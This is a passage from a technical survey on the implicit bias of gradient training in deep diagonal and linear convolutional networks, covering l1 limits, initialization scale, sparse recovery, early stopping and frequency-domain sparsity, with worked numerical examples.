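Reducing α by a factor of 100 eventually makes the unwanted weight 10 times smaller at N = 2 and about 100 times smaller at N = 3 or 4. Depth helps even more if the stored weights start at the same size at each depth, because stored weights of 0.1 give an α of 0.01 at N = 2 but 0.0001 at N = 4.

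Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, prove that this pattern holds generally when the l1 solution is unique. Their rates depend on a number ϱ between 0 and 1. Suppose we move from the l1 solution to another exact fit by adding weight to inputs outside the support. The weights on the support may then be able to shrink, and ϱ is the largest reduction in their l1 norm for each unit of l1 norm added outside. In the table's example, adding 1 to the second weight lets the first fall by ½, so ϱ = ½. For a fixed data set, the l1 distance from the limit shrinks in proportion to α^(1−ϱ) at N = 2 and to α at N = 3 or more. They prove lower bounds as well as upper bounds, so these rates can't be improved.

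A value of ϱ close to 1 means that another fit has almost as small an l1 norm. Two-layer networks must then start from very small weights to get close to the l1 solution. For example, with inputs 1 and 0.9 and target 1, ϱ = 0.9 and the l1 solution is again (1, 0). To bring the second weight down to 0.1, the stored weights must start at about 0.000015 in a two-layer network, whereas about 0.08 is small enough in a three-layer one.

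Beyond three layers, the rate stays the same and only the constant in front of it improves. As ϱ approaches 1, the constant grows like 1/(1 − ϱ) raised to the power N/(N − 2). For ϱ = 0.9, the relevant factor is about 1,000 at N = 3, 100 at N = 4 and 9.5 in the infinite-depth limit. Further layers therefore still help when two fits nearly tie. For ϱ = ½, the factor is about 7.7, 3.6 and 1.3 at the same depths.

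Matt and Stöger checked the rates on random problems with 60 equations, 300 unknowns and a true solution with five non-zero entries. Without noise, the distance to the l1 solution fell at the predicted rates for depths 2, 3, 6 and 9. They computed each network's limit by mirror descent, which works directly on the effective weights, so the experiment tests the formulas but not how hard it is to train from tiny weights in practice.

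Earlier guarantees required smaller starting weights, particularly for two layers. With 100 inputs, a smallest l1 norm of 1 and a tolerance of 10%, the sufficient condition of Woodworth and colleagues is met only if the stored weights of a two-layer network start below e^(−1000), which is too small for standard double-precision arithmetic to represent. They also show that the starting weights must be exponentially small if Q is to resemble the l1 norm for all possible weight vectors at once. For a particular data set, the weights can start much larger, because Q only has to rank the exact fits to that data correctly.

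Chou and colleagues bound how far the final l1 norm can exceed the smallest possible one. With 1,000 inputs, a smallest norm of 1 and α = 10⁻⁹, their bound on the excess is 58% at N = 2, 1.8% at N = 3 and 0.3% at N = 4. The bound shrinks like α^(1−2/N), which is faster with every added layer. The results of Matt and Stöger show that the excess itself shrinks at the same rate at every depth from three upwards, so the faster rates beyond three layers come from the looseness of the bound.

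A smaller initialization also lengthens the first plateau. Woodworth and colleagues and Chou and colleagues describe a trade-off between getting close to the l1 solution and training in a reasonable time.

### When several fits have the same l1 norm

A small l1 norm doesn't guarantee that the weights are close to an l1 solution. If the inputs are 1 and 0.999 and the target is 1, the weights (0, 1.001) fit the data with an l1 norm within about 0.1% of the minimum, but the l1 solution is (1, 0). *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation* (Wind, Antun and Hansen, 2023) therefore bounds the distance to a specific l1 solution. The constants in its bounds depend on the inputs. The paper proves that no constants can work for all data sets, because they would yield an algorithm that computes l1 solutions to any accuracy, and earlier work had shown that no such algorithm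 exists.

They also analyse the case where several fits tie for the smallest l1 norm. At N = 2, the network approaches the tied solution with the highest entropy, −Σ|β| ln|β|, which favours spreading weight over many inputs. At N = 3 or more, it approaches the one with the largest lp penalty for p = 2/N, whereas the nearest-fit rule would minimize that penalty.

The simplest case where solutions tie on l1 norm is a single training example with two inputs equal to 1 and a target of 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all fit it exactly and have an l1 norm of 1. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal by symmetry, so a network of any depth ends at (½, ½). Among solutions with equal l1 norms, these networks tend to reach the denser ones.

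### Waiting times and unequal starts

With three or more layers, the l1 limit requires equal starting weights. Chou and colleagues allow different inputs to have different starts, while keeping the N factors of each power equal. At N = 2 the limit is still the l1 norm. At N = 3 or more it is a weighted l1 norm, where the penalty per unit of weight is c^(−(N−2)) and c is the starting value of that weight's factors. Halving the starting factors of one input doubles its penalty at N = 3 and quadruples it at N = 4. Positive and negative weights on the same input can have different penalties.

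*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* extends the result to factors that all start at different values, and explains where the penalties come from. Its main example has three layers, so each effective weight is a product pqr, where r is the factor closest to zero. The factors start at εp₀, εq₀ and εr₀ for some tiny ε.

While all the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero and the error is close to the target itself. The correlation g between the input and the error is therefore nearly constant, and dr/dt = g · pq. As with two layers, the differences p² − r² and q² − r² never change, so p and q can be expressed in terms of r. That leaves one equation for r, and solving it gives the time until the weight reaches ordinary size:

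waiting time = D/(ε|g|), where D = ∫ dx / [√(x² + p₀² − r₀²) · √(x² + q₀² − r₀²)].

When p₀ and q₀ are positive and the weight grows in the positive direction, the integral runs from r₀ to infinity. D is the distance described earlier, now measured in units of 1/ε, and |g| is the speed. If all three factors start at ε, D is 1 in the positive direction and infinite in the negative direction, so the weight can never become negative. If they start at ε, ε and 0, D is π/2 in both directions.

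The input with the shortest waiting time enters first. Its weight then settles at the value that minimizes the loss, in a time that doesn't depend on ε and is negligible compared with the wait. This changes the error and therefore the speeds of the remaining inputs, but they keep the distance they have already covered. When the next input finishes its distance, it enters, and all the active weights adjust together to reduce the loss further. An active weight can't change sign during this adjustment, because it would first have to return to the tiny values near its start, where movement is extremely slow. The process repeats until the fit is exact.

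The coefficients in the limiting norm are the distances D. The distance an input has covered is its speed added up over time, so the vector of distances covered is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Inputs with non-zero weights have covered their full distance D, while the others have covered at most theirs. These are the conditions for minimizing an l1 norm in which the absolute value of each weight is multiplied by its D, with separate values of D for positive and negative weights.

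### A start that favours the denser fit

With inputs 2 and 1 and target 2, the two single-input fits are (1, 0) and (0, 2). In a three-layer network with equal factors within each weight, the slower second input enters first if its factors start more than twice as large as the first's, just as with independent inputs. The network then ends near (0, 2), whose l1 norm is twice the smallest possible. Because one input is always enough to fit a single example exactly, an uneven start can change which input the network uses but not how many.

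We need a third input for the number to change. Suppose the two earlier examples with target 1 have a third input equal to 1 in both. The weights (0, 0, 1) then fit the data, and this fit is both the sparsest and the one with the smallest l1 norm. Suppose the factors of the three weights start at 0.01, 0.0099 and 0.004. The distances are the reciprocals, about 100, 101 and 250, and the initial speeds are 1, 1 and 2.

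The first input enters after about 100 units of time and fits the first example. By then the third has covered 200 of its 250 units, but its speed has dropped to 1 because only the second example still has an error. The second input has about one unit left and the third has 50, so the second enters next and fits the second example. The network ends near (1, 1, 0), using two inputs when one would have been enough. If all the factors had started at 0.01, the third input would have entered after 50 units of time and fitted both examples by itself.

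Shrinking all three starts by the same factor doesn't help, because it lengthens all the waiting times equally. In a two-layer network, where waiting times are logarithmic, the third input would enter first even from these starts, after about 2.8 units compared with 4.6 for the others. Random initial weights can easily differ by a factor of 2.5, so the plain l1 result for deeper networks requires more careful initialization than its small-start condition suggests.

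*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* gives a milder example with four inputs and two training examples. The plain l1 solution uses the third and fourth inputs. Halving the penalty on the first input gives a solution that still uses two inputs, but they are now the first and fourth.

### The path to the solution

The loss hardly changes between one entry and the next. Each plateau lies near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. In 2023 Scott Pesme and Nicolas Flammarion proved that a two-layer diagonal network, in the limit where its starting weights go to zero, moves from saddle to saddle until it reaches the l1 solution. They also gave an algorithm that computes the sequence of saddles. The waiting-time argument generalizes their algorithm, which covers the case where all the distances are equal.

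Pesme and Flammarion also showed that diagonal networks don't follow the greedy rule that Li and colleagues proposed for matrices. One reason to expect a difference is that each input's progress towards entering the fit accumulates during training, so an input can enter because of its correlation with earlier errors even when it isn't the best addition to the current fit.

These jumps are sometimes clear only with extremely small starting values. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* tests its theory on a more general kind of two-layer model, using a starting scale of 10⁻⁶⁰ and high-precision arithmetic. The plateaus then match the values the algorithm predicts.

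For two layers, the training path is also closely linked to the lasso path, the set of solutions obtained by gradually lowering the strength of an explicit l1 penalty. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2026) reports that the average of the effective weights from the start of training up to time t corresponds to the lasso solution with penalty strength 1/T, where T = 2t/ln(1/α) is a rescaled time.

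The total G from the two-layer derivation explains the match. The error is a linear function of the weights, so G equals t times the correlation between the input and the error of the averaged weights. A weight reaches ordinary size when 2G is about ln(1/α), and 2G can't grow much larger than that. The correlation for the averaged weights is therefore at most 1/T in absolute value, and equals 1/T for active inputs. These conditions define a lasso solution with penalty 1/T.

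In the example with inputs 2 and 1 and target 2, the first weight jumps from 0 to 1 at T = ¼ and stays at 1. Its average is 1 − 1/(4T) from then on. At T = 2.5 the averaged weights are (0.9, 0), the same as the earlier lasso solution with penalty 0.4, although the current weights already fit the data exactly.

The match between the averaged weights and the lasso path can fail when a weight grows and later shrinks back to zero, because its average stays non-zero after the input has stopped being active. Berthier proves that the match is exact if every weight on the lasso path, multiplied by T, moves in only one direction as T increases. Otherwise the match is approximate, with an error bound that grows with the amount of backtracking. The condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems with three examples and four inputs. In Berthier's tests on four such problems, with starting values of 10⁻⁵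 (comparable to α), the averaged weights came within 4% of the lowest lasso objective, and the gap was about ten times smaller where the condition held.

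## Recovering a sparse signal from few or noisy measurements

The discussion so far has covered which exact fit training reaches when the labels are exact. Whether that fit predicts well on new data depends on how the labels were generated. Statisticians study this through a recovery problem, in which a hidden weight vector with few non-zero entries generates the labels, often with added noise, and the task is to find that vector from fewer examples than there are input features. If a preference for sparse weights improves prediction, it should do so here, where the true weights are sparse.

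Li, Hegde and colleagues (*Implicit Sparse Regularization*, 2021) studied this problem for diagonal networks of any depth. Their labels are y = Xw* + ξ, where X holds n examples of p inputs, w* has k non-zero entries and ξ is random noise with standard deviation σ. The model is the same difference of powers as before, now written w = u^N − v^N, with every entry of u and v starting at α^(1/N). They train it by ordinary gradient descent on the mean squared error, without a penalty.

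### Why training has to stop

The main simulation by Li and colleagues has 500 examples and 3,000 inputs, whose values are randomly 1 or −1. Five inputs have a true weight of 1 and the rest have a true weight of zero. The labels include noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Fitting all 500 noisy labels exactly takes at least 500 non-zero weights, so no exact fit can recover the true weights. This includes the exact fit with the smallest l1 norm, which training from a vanishingly small start would eventually lead to.

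But the true vector can appear on the way there. How fast an effective weight grows depends on the correlation between its input and the remaining error. For the five relevant inputs, this correlation starts near 1. An irrelevant input also has some correlation with the error, because it overlaps by chance with the noise and with the relevant inputs, whose contribution is still missing from the fit. With 500 examples and 3,000 inputs, the largest chance overlap with the relevant inputs is typically about 0.36, and the largest with the noise is about 0.08.

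Small effective weights grow more slowly, so the relevant weights become large while the irrelevant ones are still close to their starting values. Once the relevant weights are learned, the error they were leaving disappears, and with it the first kind of overlap. The overlap with the noise remains and keeps increasing some irrelevant weights. If training continues, these weights also become large, and the model begins to fit the noise.

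Early stopping means ending training before this happens. Li and colleagues prove that there is a window of steps in which the relevant weights have converged and the irrelevant ones are still tiny. They note that earlier studies of the same deep model, including that of Gissin and colleagues, did not need early stopping because their data had no noise. Both ends of the guaranteed window depend on the true weights and the noise, which are unknown in practice, so an engineer would normally choose when to stop by checking the error on held-out examples. This is much like choosing the strength of a lasso penalty, and for two layers the link to the lasso path makes the comparison close to exact.

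### The recovery bound

Inside the window, the squared error of the effective weights satisfies

‖w − w*‖² ≤ C · kσ² log(p)/n

with probability at least 1 − 1/(8p³), where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. In the simulation, the right-hand side is about 0.02 before multiplying by C, compared with a squared length of 5 for the true vector. A statistician who knew in advance which five inputs mattered could reach about kσ²/n, or 0.0025. The factor log(p), about 8 here, is the price of having to find them. The number of inputs enters only through this logarithm, so ten times as many irrelevant inputs would raise the bound by less than a third.

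No method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case, and the rate does not depend on the depth N. Tomas Vaškevičius, Varun Kanade and Patrick Rebeschini had already proved it for two layers, and Li and colleagues extend it to deeper models. Adding layers beyond two therefore does not improve the error guarantee, at least when the initial weights are small enough and training stops at the right time.

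The proof also requires the inputs to be nearly uncorrelated. The largest correlation between any two inputs must be below a small constant divided by kr, where r is the ratio of the largest true weight to the smallest. For random inputs, this takes on the order of k²r² examples. The best methods need only about k log(p/k), and the earlier two-layer proof depended on r only through log²(r). So when the true weights differ a lot in size, the guarantee for deeper models requires more data than the two-layer one. This may be a weakness of the proof rather than the models. In the simulation, recovery works even though the most correlated pair of inputs typically has a correlation of about 0.23, and the constants in the proof would require less than 0.005.

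### How large the start can be

Li and colleagues argue that deeper models can start from larger weights. Their theorem requires the initial weight scale α to be below several limits, some of which rise with depth N. One limit is (1/8)^(2N/(N−2)), which is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at N = 3, 2 × 10⁻⁴ at N = 4 and 1/64 in the infinite-depth limit.

Another limit, however, is (ε/(p+1))⁴ at every depth, where ε is the precision that the theorem guarantees. With the simulation's numbers, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, far below all the others. For realistic numbers of inputs, the theorem therefore permits the same start at three layers as at ten, so the argument for larger starts has to rest on the growth equation and on experiments.

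The experiments support it. With α = 10⁻⁶, an initialization far larger than the theorem allows, models with two, three and five layers all recover the five weights. Li and colleagues then raise α to 0.002, repeat each simulation 30 times and plot the median error. The two-layer model fails at this larger α, but adding layers makes recovery possible and then improves it.

A rough calculation with the growth equation suggests that the irrelevant weights cause most of the error in the two-layer model but not in the five-layer one. When the relevant weights reach full size, each of the 2,995 irrelevant weights is tiny, but their combined l2 norm is about 0.17 with two layers, 0.06 with three and 0.04 with five. By comparison, noise in the five relevant weights causes an error of about 0.05.

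Deeper models take longer to train. The step size has to shrink roughly as 1/N² for training to remain stable, and Li and colleagues used 1/(5N²). Their theorem also makes the step proportional to α, which would make training far too slow in practice. The weights in deeper models also stay near zero for longer. For α = 10⁻⁶, the growth equation predicts that a relevant weight reaches 90% of its target after about 40 steps at N = 2, 750 at N = 3 and 17,000 at N = 5.

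A two-layer model can avoid its problem by starting at a smaller value, which adds few steps because its waiting time grows only logarithmically as the starting value shrinks. By the same equation, five layers starting at 0.002 need about 180 steps, more than four times as many as two layers starting at 10⁻⁶. In this simulation, extra depth makes the result less sensitive to the starting value but doesn't produce a good result in fewer steps.

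### How long the window stays open

Li and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the guaranteed stopping window contains more steps as depth grows. They use the same step size and the same starting value of u and v at every depth. In their simulation, that value is 0.005, so the effective weights start at about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers but 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ with four. Part of the longer window must come from this smaller start, because they show separately that a smaller start widens the window at any fixed depth above two.

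Li and colleagues removed this difference in further simulations, with 100 examples and 200 inputs, by setting α to 10⁻⁵ at every depth. They did so because, with a fixed starting value for u and v, the deeper models would have needed a very large number of steps to leave the region near zero. The window still grew from two layers to four. A simplified version of this comparison, with a relevant input whose target is 1 and an irrelevant input whose correlation with the noise stays at 0.1, shows how. With α = 10⁻⁵ and a step size of 0.01, the growth equation gives these times.

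| Depth N | Relevant weight reaches 0.9 | Irrelevant weight reaches 0.1 | Ratio of the two times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 170 steps | 1,150 steps | 6.7 |
| 3 | 770 steps | 7,400 steps | 9.5 |
| 4 | 2,000 steps | 20,000 steps | 9.9 |

The window is about 18 times longer with four layers than with two, mostly because training is slower. Relative to the time needed to learn the signal, the window grows by less than 50%, and nearly all of that gain comes with the third layer. A deep model would therefore be easier to stop in time for someone who checks the held-out error every thousand steps, but the difference would be much smaller for someone who checks at fixed fractions of the training run.

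In another simulation, Li and colleagues gave the relevant inputs weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Deeper models learned these weights in more clearly separated phases, as one would expect from the analysis of incremental learning. Li and colleagues don't prove this for noisy data.

### When some measurements are badly wrong

Ma and Fattahi (2022), in *Blessing of Nonconvexity in Deep Linear Models*, consider labels that are mostly exact, but a random fraction have errors of any size. With squared error, a few very wrong labels would dominate training, so they minimize the average absolute error instead. This is often called an l1 loss, but it applies to the prediction errors and is not a penalty on the weights. Their model is a diagonal network with a separate weight vector in each layer, and the true weights are sparse and non-negative.

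The main example has 500 unknown weights and 300 measurements, 10% of which are corrupted with large noise. The one-layer model soon fits the corrupted labels and ends far from the true weights. The two-layer model does better, and the three-layer model does better still, although it takes longer. In another experiment, models with four, five and six layers all beat the one- and two-layer models, but have similar errors to one another.

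The theorems follow the same pattern. For a small enough step size, the error of a two-layer model is proportional to α raised to a power somewhat below 1, while with three or more layers it is proportional to α itself. The same difference appeared in the distance from the l1 solution for exact data. The bound doesn't improve beyond three layers. The proof for three or more layers requires more measurements than the two-layer proof when the true weights differ widely in size.

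Deeper models need more steps to become accurate. To make the error ten times smaller, a two-layer model needs slightly more than ten times as many steps, a three-layer model about 22 times as many, and an infinitely deep one 100 times as many. These figures assume a constant step size. Ma and Fattahi found that shrinking the step size exponentially during training could cut the number of steps by a factor of up to 1,000, though they have not proved this.

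They conclude that early stopping is less important in deep models, because training stays close to the true signal for longer. If a model takes T steps to get close, the guarantee lasts until about step T · √(m(1−q)²/k), where m is the number of measurements, q the corrupted fraction and k the number of non-zero weights. With 300 measurements, 10% corruption and five non-zero weights, that is about step 7T, ignoring constants. The multiple doesn't depend on depth, so a three-layer model stays close for longer than a two-layer one because its T is larger, much as in the table above. During this period, however, the bound for two layers loosens to roughly the square root of α, while for deeper models it remains proportional to α.

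Ma and Fattahi attribute the long stay near the true solution to the shape of the loss there. In that region, all N factors of an irrelevant input's weight are close to zero. Moving each factor by 0.1 changes the effective weight by 0.01 with two layers, 0.001 with three and 0.0001 with four. The true solution usually isn't a minimum, because the training loss can still fall if these weights grow to fit the corrupted labels, but the slope away from it is very gentle.

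This flatness depends on the factors being balanced, meaning similar in size. A model could also represent the truth by putting all the true weights in one layer and filling the others with ones, but the loss near that solution is as steep as in a one-layer model. Training from small, equal weights leads to the balanced solution, in which every layer has approximately the same support as the true vector. The stored weights are then sparse too, but less clearly so in deeper models. If α is 10⁻⁶, the factors of an irrelevant input stay near 0.001 with two layers but near 0.1 with six.

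Experiments outside diagonal networks are more mixed. Ma and Fattahi recovered a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 from 180 measurements, 5% of them corrupted, and four layers did better than two or three. A four-layer ReLU network trained on 1,500 examples, 5% of them with corrupted labels, also learned a function that depended on 2 of 50 inputs about as accurately as a network of that kind can represent it.

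*Blessing of Depth in Linear Regression*, the conference version of the paper, also reports experiments on image networks with 18, 34 and 50 layers, trained after randomizing 10% of the labels. With absolute error as the loss, accuracy rose with depth on a task with 100 classes (73.1%, 74.9% and 76.5%) but fell on one with ten classes (94.2%, 93.1% and 92.7%). These are the best test accuracies reached during training, so they would not reveal overfitting later in a run. Networks of different depths also compute different sets of functions, and the experiment doesn't measure sparsity. The results better support the choice of absolute error, which beat the usual classification loss in all six comparisons.

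### When there are few measurements

With too few measurements, a model can fit its training data and still be wrong, even without noise. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) studied this in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*. In grokking, a model fits its training data long before it predicts well on new data.

The first example is a one-layer model with 100 unknown weights, five of them non-zero, and 30 measurements. With a very weak l1 penalty, the training error falls quickly while the weights are still far from their true values. The penalty then slowly moves the weights through solutions that fit the measurements exactly until they reach the sparse one. The delay is inversely proportional to the step size times the strength of the penalty. A weaker penalty therefore takes longer, but it gives a more accurate final answer. An l2 penalty doesn't recover the true weights.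 If the initial weights are large, it does produce a sudden drop in error, which can look like grokking on an ordinary scale, but the weights shrink without becoming sparse.

Notsawo and colleagues then remove the penalty and vary the number of measurements and the depth, from one to four layers. Without an l1 penalty, the one-layer model can't recover the sparse vector, but the deeper ones can, and for a given number of measurements their error falls as depth increases. The delay between fitting the data and recovering the sparse vector is very short with two layers and vanishes with three or four. During training, the error falls in steps separated by plateaus, and deeper models take longer to train.

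In this comparison, the deeper models also start with smaller effective weights. Each factor in the models with two or more layers starts at a random value of about 0.001, so the effective weights start at around 10⁻⁶ with two layers, 10⁻⁹ with three and 10⁻¹² with four. A smaller start by itself brings a diagonal network closer to the l1 solution, so the experiment can't separate this effect from that of depth. It does suggest that random, unequal starting values needn't prevent recovery in practice, though they can in principle lead a deep network to the wrong solution.

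At four layers, the error rises again with more measurements, which Notsawo and colleagues attribute to stopping the runs too soon. They also found that weights that started too close to zero got stuck there. With a fixed training budget, the deepest model could therefore be the worst choice even on a problem that suits it.

### What happens when the target is dense

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a sparse target. The earlier example with inputs 2 and 1 and label 2 shows how much this choice matters. A two-layer model started from tiny weights recovers the true weights if they are the l1 solution (1, 0), but misses by 0.45 if they are the l2 solution (0.8, 0.4). A one-layer model does the reverse, recovering the l2 solution and missing the l1 solution by the same 0.45. The training example is identical in both cases, so we can't tell from the data which preference is right.

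Minimizing the l1 norm can recover a sparse vector from fewer measurements than minimizing the l2 norm. If the measurements are suitably random, l1 minimization needs on the order of s · log(d/s) of them to recover s non-zero weights among d unknowns. For five non-zero weights among 100, that is a constant times about 15, and 30 measurements were enough in the experiment with the l1 penalty. Notsawo and colleagues prove that l2 minimization generally can't recover the true vector exactly from fewer measurements than unknowns, so it needs about 100 in this case.

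The l2 solution contains only the part of the true vector that lies in the directions the measurements cover. With 30 random measurements of 100 unknowns, it misses on average 70% of the true vector's squared length. This share is the same for sparse and dense targets, because rotating a vector doesn't change its l2 norm.

If all 100 weights are non-zero and unrelated, no method can find them exactly from fewer than 100 measurements. The l1 norm then loses its advantage and can increase the error. For example, if the true weights are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the smallest-l2 fit is the average of all the weight vectors that agree with the data, weighted by how likely they are, so no other method has a lower expected squared error. A sparse fit puts too much weight on some inputs and wrongly ignores others.

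Whether a target is sparse also depends on the coordinates. The vector (1, 0) becomes roughly (0.71, 0.71) if we replace the two inputs with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. One-layer training from zero gives the same predictions in both coordinate systems, but a diagonal network doesn't, because it favours sparsity only in the inputs it receives. In Notsawo and colleagues' version of the recovery problem, the signal may look dense as measured, but it is sparse in a known set of coordinates, and the model uses those. With the wrong inputs, a network of any depth could lose the whole benefit of the sparsity preference.

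Li and colleagues include one experiment with a dense target. It has 500 examples, 100 inputs whose true weights are all drawn from a standard normal distribution, and very heavy noise with a standard deviation of 25. They start the effective-weight scale at 1,000, which puts models with two, three and four layers in the kernel regime. If training stops at the right time, the results resemble those of ridge regression, which adds an l2 penalty to the squared error. They choose the strength of that penalty by cross-validation, testing it on data left out of the fit.

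Depth still affects training speed at this starting size, but deeper models now train faster. The factor that slows them near zero is now very large, and the growth equation implies that a four-layer model learns about 125 times as fast as a two-layer model at the same step size.

With more examples than inputs, there is only one best fit to the training data, so this experiment tests the path to that fit rather than a choice among exact fits. The path matters because the noise is heavy. If the 100 inputs were exactly uncorrelated, the best fit would have an expected squared error of 125 in the weights, worse than the 100 from setting every weight to zero. With the ideal penalty for each, ridge regression would reduce the error to about 56 and the lasso to about 67. On this dense target, a preference for sparse weights is still better than no regularization, but an l2 preference is better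 than both.

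## Linear convolutional classifiers: sparsity in frequency

In regression from small, equal starting weights, a diagonal network approaches the solution with the smallest l1 norm, whether it has two layers or twenty. In classification, the implicit penalty changes with depth. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) derives this dependence for diagonal networks and for linear convolutional networks, where the sparsity appears only after a change of coordinates.

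### Classification and the margin

Each training example now has a label y of 1 or −1, and a linear classifier predicts the sign of the score x·β. The data are separable if some β gives every score the right sign. Gunasekar and colleagues use the exponential loss, the sum of exp(−y x·β) over the examples, which behaves like the more common logistic loss when the scores are large. The weights never stop growing under this loss, but the predicted labels depend only on the direction of β, which can converge.

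The margin of a classifier is the smallest value of y x·β among the training examples, divided by the norm of β. With the l2 norm, it is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Maximizing the margin is the same as finding the smallest-norm β for which y x·β is at least 1 on every example, and different norms generally give different classifiers. Daniel Soudry and colleagues had already shown that gradient descent on a one-layer model converges to the direction with the largest l2 margin.

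### Convolution as a product at each frequency

A convolutional layer slides a filter along its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. For an input h with D entries and a filter w, a circular convolution computes

h′[d] = (1/√D) · Σ w[k] · h[d + k],

where the sum runs over k and positions past the end wrap round to the beginning. A full-width filter has D weights, as many as the input has entries. The network has N − 1 such layers, followed by a fully connected layer that combines the D values into one score. Without a nonlinear step, it can represent every linear classifier and nothing else.

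The Fourier transform rewrites a list of D numbers as a sum of waves, with one coefficient for each frequency. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency. Since a convolution adds up shifted copies of its input, it multiplies each wave by a single number, which depends only on the filter's coefficient at that frequency. The coefficient of β at each frequency is therefore a product of N numbers, one per layer, which makes the network a diagonal network with frequencies in place of inputs.

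With the right scaling, the Fourier transform preserves lengths and angles. The direction of steepest descent is therefore the same in both coordinate systems, so gradient training is also equivalent in both.

### A classifier with one frequency

This example uses a single training input, x = (3, 1, 1, 1), with label 1. Its Fourier coefficients also happen to be (3, 1, 1, 1), with the 3 belonging to the constant pattern. The table gives the direction that each kind of two-layer network approaches, scaled so that the score is 1.

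| Network | β | Non-zero entries | Non-zero frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | (0.25, 0.083, 0.083, 0.083) | 4 | 4 |
| Diagonal | (0.333, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| Convolutional | (0.167, 0.167, 0.167, 0.167) | 4 | 1 |

The diagonal network keeps only the largest entry of the example, which is 3. The convolutional network keeps only the strongest frequency, which here is the constant pattern, so it weights all four positions equally. If we move the 3 to another position, the convolutional classifier still gives a score of 1, while the diagonal one gives 0.33.

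The convolutional network's stored weights are dense as well. Its filter tends to the same constant pattern, so it has no small weights to prune. *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues, 2021) connects this to uncertainty principles, by which a signal with few non-zero frequencies must be spread out in the original coordinates.

### Where the exponent comes from

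Gunasekar and colleagues first show that the stored weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the sum of their squares subject to y x·β ≥ 1 on every example. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be a minimum.

The next step is to express the sum of squares in terms of the effective weights. If N factors multiply to β, their sum of squares is smallest when each has magnitude |β|^(1/N), where it equals N · |β|^(2/N). For a diagonal network, this is an lp penalty with p = 2/N. For the convolutional network, the same penalty applies to the Fourier coefficients of β. The penalty is the l1 norm at N = 2 and a sum of square roots at N = 4. A stationary point for the stored weights doesn't always correspond to one for β, so a separate proof establishes that β itself tends to a stationary point of this penalty.

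The theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the weights and gradients converge in direction, and that the phases of the Fourier coefficients converge. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, prove that the loss goes to zero if the last layer starts smaller than the others at every frequency, for example at zero. They still assume that the gradient converges in direction, correcting an earlier version of their paper in which they claimed not to need this assumption.

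### Fully connected networks keep the l2 bias

For a fully connected linear network with one output, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces β is N‖β‖₂^(2/N), which ranks classifiers in the same order as the l2 norm. Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that such a network tends to the largest l2 margin at every depth, as a one-layer model does. Yun and colleagues prove the same for regression, where fully connected networks of any depth approach the exact fit with the smallest l2 norm as their starting weights shrink to zero.

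This is consistent with the earlier results, in which products of matrices favour low rank. With one output, the product is a single row, whose only non-zero singular value is its l2 norm, so a low-rank bias has nothing to remove. With several outputs, the rank can be higher, and Gunasekar and colleagues note that two-layer networks then favour a small sum of singular values. They suspect that more layers would strengthen this preference.

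So depth alone doesn't make a linear classifier sparse, and the architecture determines which quantities can become sparse. Yun and colleagues suggest that an engineer who wants a solution that is sparse after a particular linear transformation could build a network that is diagonal in the transformed coordinates. Lawrence and colleagues extend the convolutional result to networks built around other symmetries, such as rotations and reflections. The Fourier coefficients can then be matrices, and the bias is towards few non-zero singular values in them. In a test with the eight rotations and reflections of a square, a network built for this symmetry became sparse in the corresponding coordinates, while fully connected and ordinary convolutional networks did not.

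Filter width also matters. Real image networks use filters much narrower than the image, and Yun and colleagues work out the solutions for widths 1 and 2 with two layers and one training example. A filter of width 1 gives the l2 solution. A filter of width 2 gives a smoothed copy of the example if neighbouring entries tend to agree, and a sharpened copy if they tend to differ. For the example (3, 1, 1, 1), width 2 gives (0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.15), which has three non-zero frequencies out of four. The frequency result therefore doesn't transfer directly to practical filters, and Lawrence and colleagues cite work suggesting that no simple formula exists for filters of arbitrary width.

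### Why regression gives a different penalty

A diagonal network in which each effective weight is β = w^N, with w positive, shows where the two tasks differ. Each factor w grows at a rate proportional to g · w^(N−1), where g measures how strongly the examples push β up.

In classification, the weights eventually grow in fixed proportions. Each w must then be proportional to its own growth rate, so g is proportional to w^(2−N), or β^(2/N−1), which is the slope of β^(2/N) up to a constant. Nearly all of g comes from the examples closest to the boundary, because the exponential loss makes the others negligible. These two properties of g are the conditions for a stationary point of the penalty with p = 2/N. The starting weights don't appear in these conditions because they become negligible as the weights grow.

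In regression, the weights stop at a finite size, and the solution depends on the total of g over the whole run. By the earlier derivation, weights that start tiny and equal and become large all have nearly the same total, whatever their final size, which gives the l1 norm.

### A stationary point need not be the minimum

Gunasekar and colleagues say the penalty induces sparsity more aggressively as depth increases. That is true of the penalty, but training may not minimise it. For N above 2, the penalty's slope is infinite at zero, so a coefficient at zero satisfies the stationarity conditions however strongly the training examples favour a nonzero value. Many classifiers can therefore be stationary points without minimising the penalty.

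If the two earlier examples, with inputs (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4), now both have label 1, the three-layer penalty again favours the one-input solution (0, 0, 2.5) over (1, 1, 0). But both solutions are stationary points, and a network with equal starting weights tends to (1, 1, 0). The first two inputs each get a push of 1 from one example, while the third gets 0.4 from each example, or 0.8 in total. The third input's weight therefore grows more slowly from the same start, and its share of the total weight shrinks to zero. The network reaches the one-input classifier only if the third input's factors start more than 1.25 times as large as the others.

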